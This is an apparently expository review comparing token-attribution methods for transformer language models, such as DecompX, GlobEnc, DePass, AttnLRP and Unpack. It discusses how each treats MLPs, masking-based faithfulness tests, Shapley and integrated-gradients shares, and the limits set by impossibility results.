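Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Masking the top-ranked word lowers this to 0.60, and masking the top two lowers it to 0.30. The drops are 0.35 and 0.65, so the average drop is 0.50. A ranking that began with "the" and "of" would score close to zero.

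Hong and colleagues use two related measures for DePass, both based on the relative change in probability:

$$\Delta p = \left|\frac{p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x)}{p(\hat y \mid x)}\right|.$$

Comprehensiveness is this change when the top-ranked tokens are missing, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the change when only the top-ranked tokens remain, so lower is better. These figures aren't comparable with AOPC, which uses the absolute change in probability. If a word's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05, AOPC counts 0.15, while comprehensiveness counts 75%.

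### DecompX and GlobEnc with and without MLPs

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base models fine-tuned for four English tasks. Three are the sentiment, inference and hate speech tasks from the GlobEnc experiments. The fourth, QNLI, is to determine whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table also gives the models' accuracy on the masked texts, where lower is better.

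| Dataset | AOPC with MLPs | AOPC without MLPs | Accuracy with MLPs (%) | Accuracy without MLPs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 40.80 | 53.05 |
| MNLI | 0.703 | 0.601 | 32.64 | 40.22 |
| QNLI | 0.453 | 0.452 | 57.50 | 55.97 |
| HateXplain | 0.612 | 0.546 | 38.71 | 41.24 |

Including MLPs clearly improved the ranking on SST-2 and MNLI, and improved it somewhat less on HateXplain. On QNLI it made almost no difference to AOPC, and the ranking without MLPs did slightly better on the accuracy measure. The experiments don't explain this exception.

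Even without the MLPs, DecompX had a higher AOPC on every dataset than GlobEnc, ALTI, integrated gradients and gradient times input, so the MLPs also aren't the main reason it did better than these methods. Its closest competitor on SST-2 was ALTI, with an AOPC of 0.416.

The researchers then added MLPs to GlobEnc. The table shows the AOPC when they masked the most important tokens first (higher is better) and the least important tokens first (lower is better).

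| Dataset | Most important first: GlobEnc | With MLPs | Least important first: GlobEnc | With MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.307 | 0.326 | 0.111 | 0.087 |
| MNLI | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.205 | 0.171 |
| QNLI | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.151 | 0.134 |
| HateXplain | 0.401 | 0.406 | 0.204 | 0.185 |

Including the MLPs gives better results in all eight comparisons, but the gains are small. They range from 0.005 to 0.035 when the most important tokens are removed first. Even with MLPs, GlobEnc did worse than integrated gradients on all four datasets in that test.

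GlobEnc probably gains less because it passes only vector lengths to the next layer, whereas in DecompX later neurons and the classifier can respond to the directions that the MLP added. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the residual connection and normalisation undo much of an MLP's effect on their map. This fits GlobEnc's small gain, because their map also consists of lengths.

On SST-2, including MLPs raised DecompX's AOPC by 0.133 but GlobEnc's by only 0.019, so how much a method gains from MLPs seems to depend on its other components.

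### Removing the biases or the classification head

Modarressi and colleagues also removed the biases and the classification head from DecompX, one at a time. The table shows how the AOPC changed from the full version.

| Dataset | Without biases | Without MLPs | Without classification head |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | +0.008 | −0.133 | −0.339 |
| MNLI | +0.002 | −0.102 | −0.112 |
| QNLI | −0.016 | −0.001 | −0.073 |
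| HateXplain | +0.003 | −0.066 | −0.177 |

The biases hardly affect the ranking of tokens, which was very slightly better without them on three datasets. Modarressi and colleagues still recommend including them because they affect the signs of the contributions. In one MNLI example, the tokens kept the same order with and without biases, but only the version with biases showed clearly which tokens supported the label and which opposed it.

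Removing the head caused the largest loss in AOPC on every dataset. But this removal changes two things at once, because it leaves out the classifier's weights and also ranks tokens by the length of their final contribution vectors, which has no sign.

The sign alone can make a large difference. Suppose three tokens contribute 2.0, 0.3 and −1.5 to the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits and, for simplicity, that masking a token removes exactly its contribution. The total is 0.8, so the probability of "positive" is 0.69.

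| Tokens masked | Ranked by signed contribution | Ranked by absolute size |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Two | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Both rankings put the token with a contribution of 2.0 first, so it is masked first. The ranking by absolute size puts the token with −1.5 next. That token opposed the prediction, so masking it restores most of the model's confidence. The score falls from 0.48 to 0.29 even though the sizes of the contributions are exactly right.

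One could separate the two causes by keeping the classifier and ranking tokens by the absolute values of their class scores. Modarressi and colleagues don't report this test. Hong and colleagues tested absolute values for DePass, but for attention heads and neurons rather than tokens.

The sign also affects comparisons between methods. GlobEnc and ALTI give only unsigned scores, so part of DecompX's lead over them may come from its signed scores, which show which tokens oppose the label. When the researchers masked the least important tokens first on SST-2, the AOPC for DecompX was −0.001, so the model became very slightly more confident on average. Among newer methods, Chen and colleagues note that AttnLRP gives signed scores, whereas Information Flow Routes gives scores that are never negative and don't depend on which word the user wants to explain.

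The headless version's results also show that carrying vectors between layers does not always rank tokens better if a method reduces the vectors to lengths at the end. With MLPs included in both methods, the headless version scored higher than GlobEnc on MNLI, QNLI and HateXplain, but lower on SST-2 (0.288 compared with 0.326). Even without MLPs, GlobEnc scored 0.307 on SST-2.

### Comparing MLP rules in Llama 2

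Hong and colleagues tested DePass on larger models, comparing it with attention weights, rollout and three gradient-based methods on two tasks. In one, the model must state a fact, such as who owns Audible.com. In the other, it must identify which of two people receives an object.

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, DePass had much higher comprehensiveness than the other methods on both tasks. Sufficiency was similar for all methods, with attention-based ones slightly ahead. Hong and colleagues suggest that most methods keep the key words, which would explain why sufficiency differed so little. They report similar results for smaller Llama and Qwen models.

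These tests don't isolate the MLPs, because none of them compares DePass with a version that omits the MLP's output. Hong and colleagues did vary how DePass divides that output, using about a thousand factual prompts and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Alongside the softmax rule, they tried two linear alternatives:

- "Linear-norm" subtracts the lowest match from every token's match and divides by the sum, so no token gets a negative fraction. For the neuron that receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B, A would get the whole output.
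- "Linear-weighted" divides the original activation linearly among the tokens.

The table gives the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. It should be large when the highest-ranked tokens are missing and small when the lowest-ranked are missing.

| Tokens masked | Softmax (%) | Linear-norm (%) | Linear-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% | 80.8 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Highest 20% | 87.1 | 73.6 | 66.8 |
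| Highest 50% | 98.2 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| Lowest 50% | 81.6 | 87.7 | 92.3 |
| Lowest 10% | 43.5 | 54.9 | 71.6 |

The softmax rule is best in every row. The linear-weighted rule does surprisingly badly. Masking its lowest-ranked tenth of tokens changed the probability more than masking its highest-ranked tenth, and masking the bottom half changed it about as much as masking the top half.

Linear-weighted is probably the proportional rule, but Hong and colleagues describe it in only a few words and don't give a formula. Llama 2 has gated MLPs, which their formula for DePass doesn't cover. If they used the matches with only one projection, the comparison doesn't test an equal split between gate and value.

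Even if linear-weighted is the proportional rule, its poor result could have several causes. When inputs nearly cancel, it assigns them large shares of opposite sign, which may build up over the model's 32 layers and distort the ranking. Linear-norm avoids this problem by using non-negative fractions, but it closes only 5.4 of the 21.4 points between linear-weighted and softmax in the first row. The remaining 16 points might come from softmax's exponential, which concentrates credit on the tokens that match a neuron best.

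Another possible explanation is that the measure takes the absolute value of the change, so a rise in probability counts as much as a fall. Suppose a token lowers the correct answer's probability, and masking it raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.34. A good signed method would rank this token last, but the measure would record a change of 70% and count it against the method. We don't know how often this happened, but it affects the rules unequally because some give tokens negative scores more readily than others. AOPC keeps the sign of the change, so it doesn't have this problem.

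The comparison is good evidence that the softmax rule is better on short factual prompts in this model. It doesn't show that the rule would also be better for longer texts, for classification or in BERT, where the proportional rule did well. Running both rules on the same BERT classifiers and datasets would be a useful next step.

### Checking attributions against grammar

Another kind of test uses examples where grammar indicates which word the model should rely on. Arras and colleagues tested the choice between singular and plural verbs with sentences from Wikipedia. Each has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "The letters from the minister are". A model that chooses the right verb form therefore probably used the subject.

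After preparing the text for each model, they had more than 28,000 sentences and scored only those where the model chose the correct verb form. They divided the difference between the two verb forms' logits among the tokens and recorded the subject's rank. A sentence scores 1 if the subject ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.25 if it ranks fourth.

Both relevance methods in the table, frozen attention and AttnLRP, pass credit back through the MLPs, but ALTI-Logit doesn't.

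| Model | ALTI-Logit | Frozen attention | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit, which leaves out the MLPs, is the best method in both GPT-2 models. This is evidence that an attribution doesn't have to pass through the MLPs to find the important word. However, ALTI-Logit falls well behind AttnLRP in the Llama models.

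The results can't isolate the effect of including MLPs, because ALTI-Logit differs from the other methods in more than one way. The closest comparison is with relevance propagation that freezes attention, since both methods freeze attention and the normalisation scales. But ALTI-Logit combines layers using distance-based scores that are never negative, while relevance propagation carries signed amounts. Arras and colleagues didn't test the same relevance method with and without its step through the MLPs, which would have removed these other differences.

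In GPT-2, the two relevance methods treat the MLPs identically, so the gap of 0.08 or 0.09 between them comes from attention. Differences in how methods treat attention can therefore produce a gap about as large as the 0.10 between ALTI-Logit and the better relevance method in both GPT-2 models.

In Llama, the beginning-of-text token may be part of the explanation. Arras and colleagues show five examples from the smaller Llama model in which ALTI-Logit gives a lot of credit to this token as well as to the subject. If this token often ranked first, the subject would drop to second place and the score to 0.5 in those sentences, even if the method ordered all the actual words correctly.

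Which method does better also depends on whether one measures rank or size. Arras and colleagues calculated the subject's share of all positive credit. In GPT-2 Small, this was 37% for relevance propagation with frozen attention and 34% for ALTI-Logit, the opposite of their order when measured by rank. In GPT-2 XL, the two were nearly equal, at 41% and 40%.

Results on this kind of benchmark depend on the accuracy of its labels. An earlier version, from the researchers who developed ALTI-Logit, labeled the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small with those labels, and 0.81 when Arras and colleagues matched each verb with its own subject. Their labels come from an automatic parser, so some are probably wrong, but the errors should affect all the methods similarly.

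### What masking tests miss

Masking tokens may lower the model's confidence because the input is unusual, not because a particular word is missing. Modarressi and colleagues masked tokens instead of deleting them because BERT's pre-training includes the mask token. But fine-tuning normally uses complete sentences, and a review with half its words masked resembles neither the pre-training text nor the fine-tuning text.

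This problem is worse for models that predict the next word. Hong and colleagues join the remaining tokens into a new prompt. If "by" is removed from "Audible.com is owned by", the model must continue "Audible.com is owned", and "Amazon" is no longer a natural next word. In this sense "by" matters to the prediction, although it doesn't indicate who owns the company. In such short prompts, the highest-ranked tenth may be only one token, so whether that token is a word like "by" can have a large effect on the score.

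Unnatural inputs affect the absolute scores more than the comparisons between methods, because each method masks the same number of tokens. But a method can gain an advantage by giving high ranks to the tokens that hold a sentence together.

To reduce this problem, Modarressi and colleagues also trained new BERT classifiers on only the highest-ranked tokens, so that the classifiers can adapt to incomplete texts. They kept 20% of the tokens in single-sentence tasks and 40% in two-sentence tasks. Adding MLPs to GlobEnc improved the new classifiers' scores on all four datasets.

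| Dataset | GlobEnc | GlobEnc with MLPs | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 72.4 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| MNLI | 70.4 | 75.2 | 81.0 |
| QNLI | 84.0 | 85.0 | 89.8 |
| HateXplain | 56.5 | 59.5 | 66.3 |

These gains of 1.0 to 6.7 points are the best evidence that MLPs help GlobEnc. However, the measure can favor signed methods over unsigned ones. For a mixed review that the original model classifies as positive, a signed method selects mainly positive words, so the selection itself reveals the label and makes the new classifier's task easier. This could inflate the score for DecompX, but it can't explain the improvement in GlobEnc, whose scores have no sign in either version.

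A more basic limitation is that masking tests use only how the contributions rank the tokens. Contributions of 2.0, 0.3 and −1.5 get the same AOPC as contributions of 100, 1 and −0.01. In the test with biases, spreading them over the tokens changed every contribution but hardly affected the AOPC. So a high AOPC is not evidence that one token contributed twice as much as another, even for a method whose contributions add up exactly to the logit.

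The tests also don't cover tokens that the researchers can't mask. According to Modarressi and colleagues, DecompX without biases gives too much weight to special tokens, such as the separator between two sentences. This doesn't lower its score, because the special tokens stay in the text whatever their rank.

Finally, a ranking that is faithful to one model may be of little use for another. *FrugalPrompt* used BERT to score tokens and then gave shortened prompts to larger models. With half the tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini classified sentiment correctly 93% of the time when GlobEnc selected them, 64% when DecompX did, and about 89% when they were selected at random. On maths problems, DecompX did better than GlobEnc, with 53% against 33%. These results don't contradict the tests on BERT, because the scores described BERT and a different model answered. But they suggest that a higher AOPC is a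 poor reason to choose a method for shortening prompts.

### The dispute over removing one token at a time

A simpler standard, like the blanking test Abnar and Zuidema used for rollout, compares an attribution method's scores with the effect of removing each token on its own. Value Zeroing's developers used this standard when they combined its single-layer maps across a whole model. Modarressi and colleagues found that the combined maps ranked tokens poorly in tests on RoBERTa, even though Value Zeroing runs the real MLP in every layer. They attribute the earlier, more favourable results to the single-token standard, but acknowledge that differences in the tasks may have contributed.

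They object that removing one token at a time misses interactions between tokens. In "The movie was great and amusing", either adjective may be enough to make the review positive. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.98 with both adjectives, 0.97 with only one and 0.30 with neither. Removing one at a time gives each a score of 0.01, so both look unimportant, but masking both together would lower the probability by 0.68.

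*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defends single-token removal as a reference because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, not on how someone chose to divide its internal calculations. The paper compares it with two relevance methods on BERT classifiers for short film-review sentences (SST) and full-length reviews (IMDB). The combined masking score is the model's output when the least relevant tokens are masked first minus its output when the most relevant are masked first, so higher is better.

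| Ranking | Correlation with single removal, SST | Masking score, SST | Masking score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token removal | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Relevance with frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 6.36 |

On SST, frozen attention agrees more closely with single removal, but AttnLRP has the higher masking score. Both methods pass relevance through BERT's MLPs in the same way, so this comparison is between their rules for attention. It still shows that the choice of test can change which rule looks better.

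Ranking tokens by single removal also gave the lowest masking score of the three on both datasets. The difference was tiny on short sentences and large on full reviews. This supports Modarressi and colleagues' objection, because a long review is more likely to express the same opinion several times, and removing one word then has little effect. Single removal is still the right way to measure the effect of removing one particular word, but masking several tokens together is a better test of whether MLPs help to find all the words behind a prediction.

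## Whether shares that add up are the right shares

Masking tests compare rankings, so they can't determine how large a token's share should be, and neither can completeness. The table shows the results of applying five methods to the GELU neuron that receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B and outputs 0.841.

| Method | Token A | Token B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 1.683 | −0.841 | 0 |
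| Tangent rule | 2.167 | −1.083 | −0.242 |
| Softmax rule | 0.801 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.477 | −0.636 | 0 |
| Removing one token at a time | 1.000 | −1.113 | 0.954 |

The shares from the first four methods add up to the output, although the tangent rule's do so only if its bias part is included. The last row gives each token's effect, which is the output with both tokens minus the output without that token. The two effects sum to −0.113, which is far from the output.

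Even the direction of B's effect depends on the method. B supports the output under the softmax rule and opposes it under all the others.

The methods disagree because the tokens interact. Alone, A would produce 1.954 and B would produce −0.159, for a total of 1.796. Together they produce 0.841. The difference of −0.954 arises only when both are present, so it belongs to neither token in particular. Completeness requires only that the two tokens' shares of this difference add up to −0.954. Shapley values assign half to each token. The proportional rule assigns −0.272 to A and −0.683 to B, while the softmax rule assigns −1.153 to A and +0.199 to B. Removal effects count the interaction twice, because removing either token removes all of it.

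### Principles that would select a rule

Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. Here the players are the $n$ tokens, and $v(S)$ is the neuron's output when only the tokens in the group $S$ supply input. The tokens join one at a time, and each receives the change in output when it joins. Its share is the average over all possible orders $\pi$:

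$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P^{\pi}_k \cup \{k\}\big) - v\big(P^{\pi}_k\big)\Big],$$

where $P^{\pi}_k$ is the group that joined before token $k$. If A joins first, it gets 1.954 and B gets −1.113. If B joins first, it gets −0.159 and A gets 1.000. The averages are 1.477 and −0.636.

Shapley proved that, for such games, only this division meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the total, and two players with the same effect must get the same share. A player who never changes the result must get nothing. If one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it must be the sum of that player's shares in the other two. The softmax rule violates the third requirement, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls sensitivity, because it gives a share even to a token that supplies nothing to the neuron.

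The proportional rule also meets these requirements, in the form that applies to continuous inputs. It differs from Shapley values in the path from no input to the actual input. Integrated gradients, which gives the proportional shares here, raises both inputs together along a straight line. Shapley values average the results of two paths, one that adds all of A and then all of B, and one that adds B first. The shares add up to the same total along any path between these two points.

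One argument for the straight path is that its shares don't depend on how finely one divides the text. Suppose a tokeniser splits A into two pieces that supply 1 each. A's total Shapley value rises from 1.477 to 1.546, while its proportional share stays at 1.683. If one cuts both tokens into ever smaller pieces, the Shapley values approach the proportional shares. The argument for Shapley values is that they use only outputs the neuron would produce with some tokens present and others absent, whereas the straight path depends on inputs in which a token is only partly present, which no text supplies.

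Both methods also need a starting point, which was zero input for the figures above but could be a reference text instead. If that text contributed 1 to the neuron from A's position and nothing from B's, the pre-activation would be 1 in both texts, so the neuron's output would be the same too. Integrated gradients would then give A 1.083 and B −1.083.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies attribution methods by such choices, including the baseline, the path and the rule for conserving a quantity through a network. It cites an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, however, shows formally that methods satisfying a standard set of axioms tend to produce similar attributions. The two findings are compatible if the six methods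 differ in their axioms or baselines.

Kobayashi and colleagues got similar maps from Shapley values and integrated gradients on BERT-tiny, which is reassuring, but they tested only ten inputs of at most 15 tokens. They also compared only the average amount of reordering, and two methods can reorder a map by the same amount while moving different tokens. A larger check would have been slow, since even the two Shapley methods that rely on sampling took more than 15 minutes on a 15-token input, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

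### What the impossibility results rule out

People often use an attribution to judge how a model would respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can fail badly for methods that are both complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

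For example, when the neuron receives 2 from A and −1 from B, integrated gradients depends only on the activation function's values at 0 and 1. Any smooth curve through the same two points would give A a share of 1.683 and B a share of −0.841, even if the curve were falling steeply at 1. With such a curve, a little more input from A would lower the output, whereas with GELU it raises the output.

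Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's judgement as a statistical test between two kinds of model, such as models whose output rises with a feature and models whose output falls. The test must work for every model of each kind. No test that uses only a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. In a medical example they give, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a clinical trial's eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of patient survival. In general, a value near zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

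The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, and one GELU neuron with a known curve is not such a class. It also covers methods that depend only on a model's function, the input and a baseline. DecompX and DePass also depend on how the network calculates that function, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. The underlying problem still affects them, because a single number per token can't describe how the output would respond to every change in that token. The researchers also found failures in practice on eight datasets, but these contained tables and images, not text.

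Hong and colleagues cite these theorems as a difficulty for gradient-based methods. That is fair for integrated gradients, but the difficulty comes from completeness and the baseline, and DePass is also complete. For very small changes, the plain gradient is more reliable. If A supplies 2.1 instead of 2, the example neuron's output rises by 0.109. The tangent slope predicts a rise of 0.108, and the proportional slope predicts 0.084.

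*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are strongly correlated. Here, "complete" describes a ranking and doesn't mean that shares add up. The proof relies on there being equally good models that depend on the features to different degrees, so the result matters more to someone who wants an explanation that survives retraining than to someone asking about one trained transformer.

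As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which requires a new run for each change being studied.

### Effects that freezing hides

A token's share also leaves out its influence on any frozen quantity. Suppose token C only affects where one head attends. At full weight, the value at token A would add 3 to the logit and the value at token B would add −1. With C present, the head puts a weight of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, so it adds 2.6. Without C, each weight would be 0.5 and the head would add 1.0. C therefore raises the logit by 1.6, but with attention frozen, the shares are 2.7 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C.

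The same applies inside an MLP. If the proportional slope stayed fixed, removing A would lower the example neuron's output by 1.683. The output actually falls by 1.000, because removing A changes the slope. A token can also switch on a neuron, which lets other tokens' inputs through, or change the normalisation scale at a position, which resizes every part there.

Hong and colleagues write that freezing attention and MLP activations "eliminates second-order effects". Freezing removes these effects from the attribution, which is why the parts add up, but the model still has them.

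Chen and colleagues provide a real case. In the earlier prompt where Bob gives a drink to Alice, GPT-2 Small has to suppress the repeated name "Bob". Wang and colleagues had already found, by intervening on the model, that some heads suppress it partly by changing the queries of the heads that copy names to the output. Part of the effect of the second "Bob" therefore passes through attention weights.

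Chen and colleagues measured this suppression by comparing 100 such prompts with controls in which all three names differ. The table shows the credit of the name in the second sentence as a percentage of all positive credit.

| Method | Predicting itself, not repeated | Predicting itself, repeated | Predicting another name, not repeated | Copying credit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance with frozen attention | 73.9 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 67% |
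| AttnLRP | 54.5 | 2.1 | −4.3 | 89% |
| Unpack | 23.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 109% |

The last column compares the fall in credit when the name is a repeat with the credit from copying (the first figure minus the third). The two relevance methods give different percentages, 67% and 89%, because they treat attention differently. This fits the idea that freezing hides part of the suppression. But nobody knows the correct percentage, and Chen and colleagues say that a higher one doesn't make a method better.

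### Second derivatives in HETA

If linear shares miss interactions, one could try to measure the interactions directly. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives to a token's score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

The gate $M_i$ is token $i$'s share of the attention flow that reaches the predicted position, weighted by the size of its value vectors. $S_i$ comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the word's log probability with respect to the input embeddings. $I_i$ measures how far masking the token moves the model's predicted distribution. The researchers set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

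The Hessian has a block for every pair of tokens. A token's own block describes how the effect of changing that token varies as it changes further, and the blocks it shares with other tokens describe interactions. HETA's estimate of $S_i$ uses only the token's own block, although an appendix defines $S_i$ with the token's whole row, which would include the interactions. The difference is large for a SwiGLU neuron in which token A supplies the gate and token B supplies the value. The output is linear in B's input, so B's own second derivative is zero, even though the output depends entirely on the interaction between the two tokens.

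Pramanik and colleagues motivate the Hessian by noting that gradients vanish in flat regions, but the Hessian also vanishes in their example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$. Raising $x_1$ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1, yet the first and second derivatives at the starting point are all zero, so neither the gradient nor the Hessian captures this effect. The masking term is more promising because it requires running the model again, so attention weights, normalisation scales and neurons can all respond.

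HETA gives up exact completeness. Its scores are never negative, and its developers expect them to add up approximately to a change in log probability only if interactions between tokens are negligible. Even this approximate sum looks doubtful from the formula, because with two tokens, gates of 0.5, no curvature and masking terms of 1, the scores total 0.5 whatever the change in log probability.

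HETA's reported results are strong. On texts that test long-range associations, it scored 9.9 on Soft-NC with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the next-best method scored 1.55. Soft-NC perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how the model's predictions shift. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, leaving out any of HETA's three components made the results worse, which suggests that the Hessian adds something but isn't evidence that HETA captures interactions. The masking term measures something close to what Soft-NC measures, and none of the competing methods carried contribution vectors through the MLPs.

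Another of the paper's measures scales all scores to sum to one, then subtracts the attribution on an irrelevant passage from the attribution on the passage that contains the answer. HETA's score can't exceed 1 under that definition, but the published figure for Llama is 5.10, which makes this measure harder to interpret. The second derivatives also take a lot of computation, so for Llama the researchers calculated them in only the last six layers.

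### How Unpack fares against interventions

Chen and colleagues tested Unpack in several ways, some more relevant to the shares than others. One test concerned how strongly each component affects later attention heads and MLPs. They gave every component an interaction score based on 1,000 sentences. They then subtracted a component's output from the inputs of all later attention blocks or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

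Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the interaction scores and the damage, averaged over layers, was between 0.72 and 0.86 for attention and between 0.86 and 0.96 for MLPs. These correlations are high, but they don't support any particular way of dividing credit, because the interaction scores measure how much a component contributes to later pre-activations and attention scores before Unpack divides anything. The researchers also chose five components per layer with widely spread scores, which makes them easier to rank.

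The input-flipping test does involve the shares. Like the earlier test of AttnLRP on Llama 2, it compares removing the most relevant tokens first with removing the least relevant first. This test removes tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. The table shows the area between the two probability curves for GPT-2 Small, averaged over 300 sentences, and how often that area was positive.

| Method | Scores add up to the explained logit | Area | Positive |
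|---|---|---|---|
| Unpack | No | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | No | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | Not in general | 0.066 | 99% |
| Relevance with frozen attention | Yes, apart from biases | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | – | −0.001 | 49% |

The method closest to completeness did worst of the four, which shows that a method can rank tokens well without completeness. It doesn't show that completeness is harmful, because the methods also differ in how they treat attention.

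Shares that add up to the wrong number can be worse than shares that don't add up. GPT-2's logits are often around −100, and adding the same amount to every logit wouldn't change its predictions. When Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP to the raw logit, most of the relevance explained this arbitrary offset, and the ranking was right for only 6% of examples. They avoided the problem by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary.

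Unpack's results also suggest that conserving credit doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Without a floor on the denominator, Unpack's divisions conserve credit exactly, but its ranking fell to chance, with a positive area for only 53% of 15 prompts. The area was positive for all 15 at every floor setting from 0.2 to 2. At a setting of 2, each division discards at least half of the credit, yet the ranking was as good as at the default of 0.8. The sample is small. Relevance propagation also conserves credit but doesn't fall to chance in this way, so the likely cause is near-cancellation in Unpack's ratios.

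Comparing each entry with the component's actual output also matters. Dividing credit according to attention weights and neuron activations alone ranked the beginning-of-text token first in 32% of the prompts with repeated names, and using the output reduced this to zero. Both methods fit the lookup view of the model.

### Contribution and causal effect

Unpack also recovers three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had established by intervention for the prompts with repeated names. In each case, the expected group appeared in at least 95% of Chen and colleagues' traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. These figures leave out the heads in the first layer (layer 0). With those heads included, the expected groups' median ranks ranged from 1 to 7.

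The layer-0 heads get high credit whether or not the prompt contains the task. When Chen and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a third name, the credit of one head that detects repetition fell from 4.39% to 0.21%, while that of one layer-0 head rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. They conclude that layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing on every prompt. Such components may still be necessary for the model to work, but their high credit is not evidence that they perform this task.

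Chen and colleagues reply that contribution and causal effect are different questions. A contribution describes the calculation the model carried out, while an intervention shows what the model would have done otherwise. In the running example, A supplied 2 to a neuron whose pre-activation was 1. The neuron would output −0.159 without A, but that is a separate fact.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats every gap between shares and removal effects as an error, but it also weakens the case for any particular set of shares. If removal effects can't be evidence against a division, the shares depend on the assumptions used to make it, and the first four rows of the opening table still fit what the neuron did equally well. Someone who uses the shares to decide which word to delete is making a causal prediction, which deleting the word can test.

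Comparing prompts with and without the task can help somewhat, but a suitable control doesn't always exist. Chen and colleagues had none for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model must choose a later year. Components that earlier interventions had linked to this task ranked higher, with a median rank of 10 against 22 for the others. But without a control, Unpack couldn't separate the components that compare the years from those that contribute to every prompt.
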